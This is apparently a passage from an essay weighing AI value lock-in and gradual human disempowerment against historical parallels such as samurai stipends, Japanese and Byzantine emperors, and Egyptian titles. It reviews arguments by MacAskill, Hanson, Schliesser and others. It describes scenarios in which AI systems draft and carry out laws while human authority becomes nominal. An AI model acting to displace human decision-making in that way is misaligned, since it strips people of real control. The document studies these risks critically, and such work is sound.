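The samurai are a useful comparison, though Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss them. After 1638 Japan had almost no wars for more than two centuries, but lords went on paying stipends to hereditary warriors because rank and custom protected the payments, although lords cut them when money ran short. Samurai also ran the domains' governments and still had their weapons, so they were never as dispensable as people might be beside capable AI systems. In the 1870s the new government, which had a conscript army, abolished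 the stipends. The case suggests that a group's privileges can long outlast the original need for the group, but are in danger when a new regime can do without it.

### Offices that last and titles that empty

In Byzantium the office of emperor outlasted dozens of men who lost it by force, because each rebel wanted to hold it himself. An arrangement between humans and AI could likewise survive changes of government, or of AI systems, if whoever took over wanted to keep it intact. It would be much more fragile if a challenger stood to gain by abolishing it.

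Japan's emperors kept their title for centuries after they had lost their power. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could end up in a similar position. Citizens would still vote and politicians would still sign laws, but AI systems would draft the laws, advise on them and carry them out. The comparisons with the Japanese emperor and the Byzantine throne are inferences.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a durable arrangement would depend on factors including institutions, the behaviour of AI systems, human incentives, and the distribution of resources, decision rights and authority. It adds that resilience would include the ability to restore meaningful human agency after a disruption. By that standard, the Japanese emperor had kept his place in the institutions but had few resources or decision rights and little authority.

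The Japanese emperor's title still mattered in 1868, because Satsuma and its allies could fight in his name. But they already had rifles and soldiers. Human sovereignty that existed only on paper could regain its force this way only if someone powerful was willing to act on it.

MacAskill's proposed AGI-based institutions are meant to provide such a guardian. An AGI would have the goal of enforcing a constitution, and officials could restart the original version of the AGI to settle what the text meant. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Egyptian priests could copy royal titles for three thousand years without being able to ask an Old Kingdom king how much power the titles had once carried. If the proposal worked, it would be the strongest reason to expect formal authority and real power to remain in the same hands for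 longer than they did in any historical state.

### What the sceptics say

The economist Robin Hanson answered MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He argued that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal, as do people's values during their lives. Software can last forever, but it needs constant repair. Hanson concluded that lock-in would require a single power with stable values to take over the world, and he doubted that any one AI system would pull ahead suddenly enough to do so.

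Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could keep its values from drifting by repeatedly resetting its AI systems to a tested state. A very cautious one could also forbid any research or philosophy that might change the systems' values. No past firm or nation could do this, partly because a rival that kept learning would have overtaken it. Hanson's examples all faced competitors, so they are weak evidence about a power that had none, and the main question is whether competition would end.

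Karnofsky, replying partly to an earlier critique by Hanson, agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He thinks this competition might still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. Otherwise the hardest-working and most aggressive beings might come to dominate, an outcome that would be predictable in outline even though nobody chose it. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's argument, similarly objected that if several immortal powers with conflicting values fought one another, natural selection would continue among them, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

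In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser objects that MacAskill's claim about million-year institutions starts from most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set one up, which he thinks is close to assuming world peace. He also thinks MacAskill gives technology too large a role and neglects institutions. Writing, for example, let people express many more ideas and did not favour any one of them. MacAskill's later essay depends less on agreement, since one country could become dominant without anyone's consent and defence-dominance could preserve several rivals. But the table of endings supports Schliesser's emphasis on institutions, because the states that lasted longest owed more to taxes, walls, succession rules and shared loyalties than to their techniques.

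Hanson has since developed a different reason to expect instability. In October 2026 he summarised a post called *Directed Culture Trials* by saying that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find new ways to adapt. In his view, they have so far adapted through mass death and fragmentation. His *civs rot* argues that when a civilisation's growth turns into decline, the other factors behind its success must have worsened too, and he groups these under the name "culture". Such a decline in culture would be an internal cause of instability that maturity might not remove. But the argument shows only that something got worse, and calling it culture does not identify the cause. Turchin's falling revenues or a run of bad harvests would fit the argument equally well.

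Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply to these doubts that lasting stability becomes more likely as time passes. If a civilisation had a 1% chance each century of entering a state it could never leave, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. No society is known to have entered such a state, which might mean that the chance is zero or that earlier rulers lacked the tools. We cannot tell which from the historical record, because no past ruler could copy himself or his officials.

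### Stable and good

A stable arrangement can be a bad one. The Tokugawa peace included severe famines and the execution of village leaders, while several southern Egyptian towns grew during the First Intermediate Period, after the Old Kingdom broke up. If the measure is whether the state survived, the Tokugawa period was a success and the First Intermediate Period was a failure, but people in those southern towns might not have seen their own period that way.

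Stability could be much worse if it were permanent. Death has limited every past tyranny, and MacAskill worries that advanced technology would remove that limit. A dictator who could design the next generation would not need to spy on his citizens, because they would approve of him from birth. MacAskill also suspects that moral progress may depend partly on new generations growing up without their elders' views. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values written into governing AI systems would stay fixed while people's moral understanding changed, and that people would lose the ability to contest them. Schliesser adds that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values came from conquest.

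In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. But some stability may be necessary to keep worse values out. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. Protecting those exceptions would require many of the same tools as protecting a fixed doctrine, including loyal AI systems and the power to stop rivals. Hanson objected in 2022 that a central power strong enough to guarantee free reflection for everyone could also end it.
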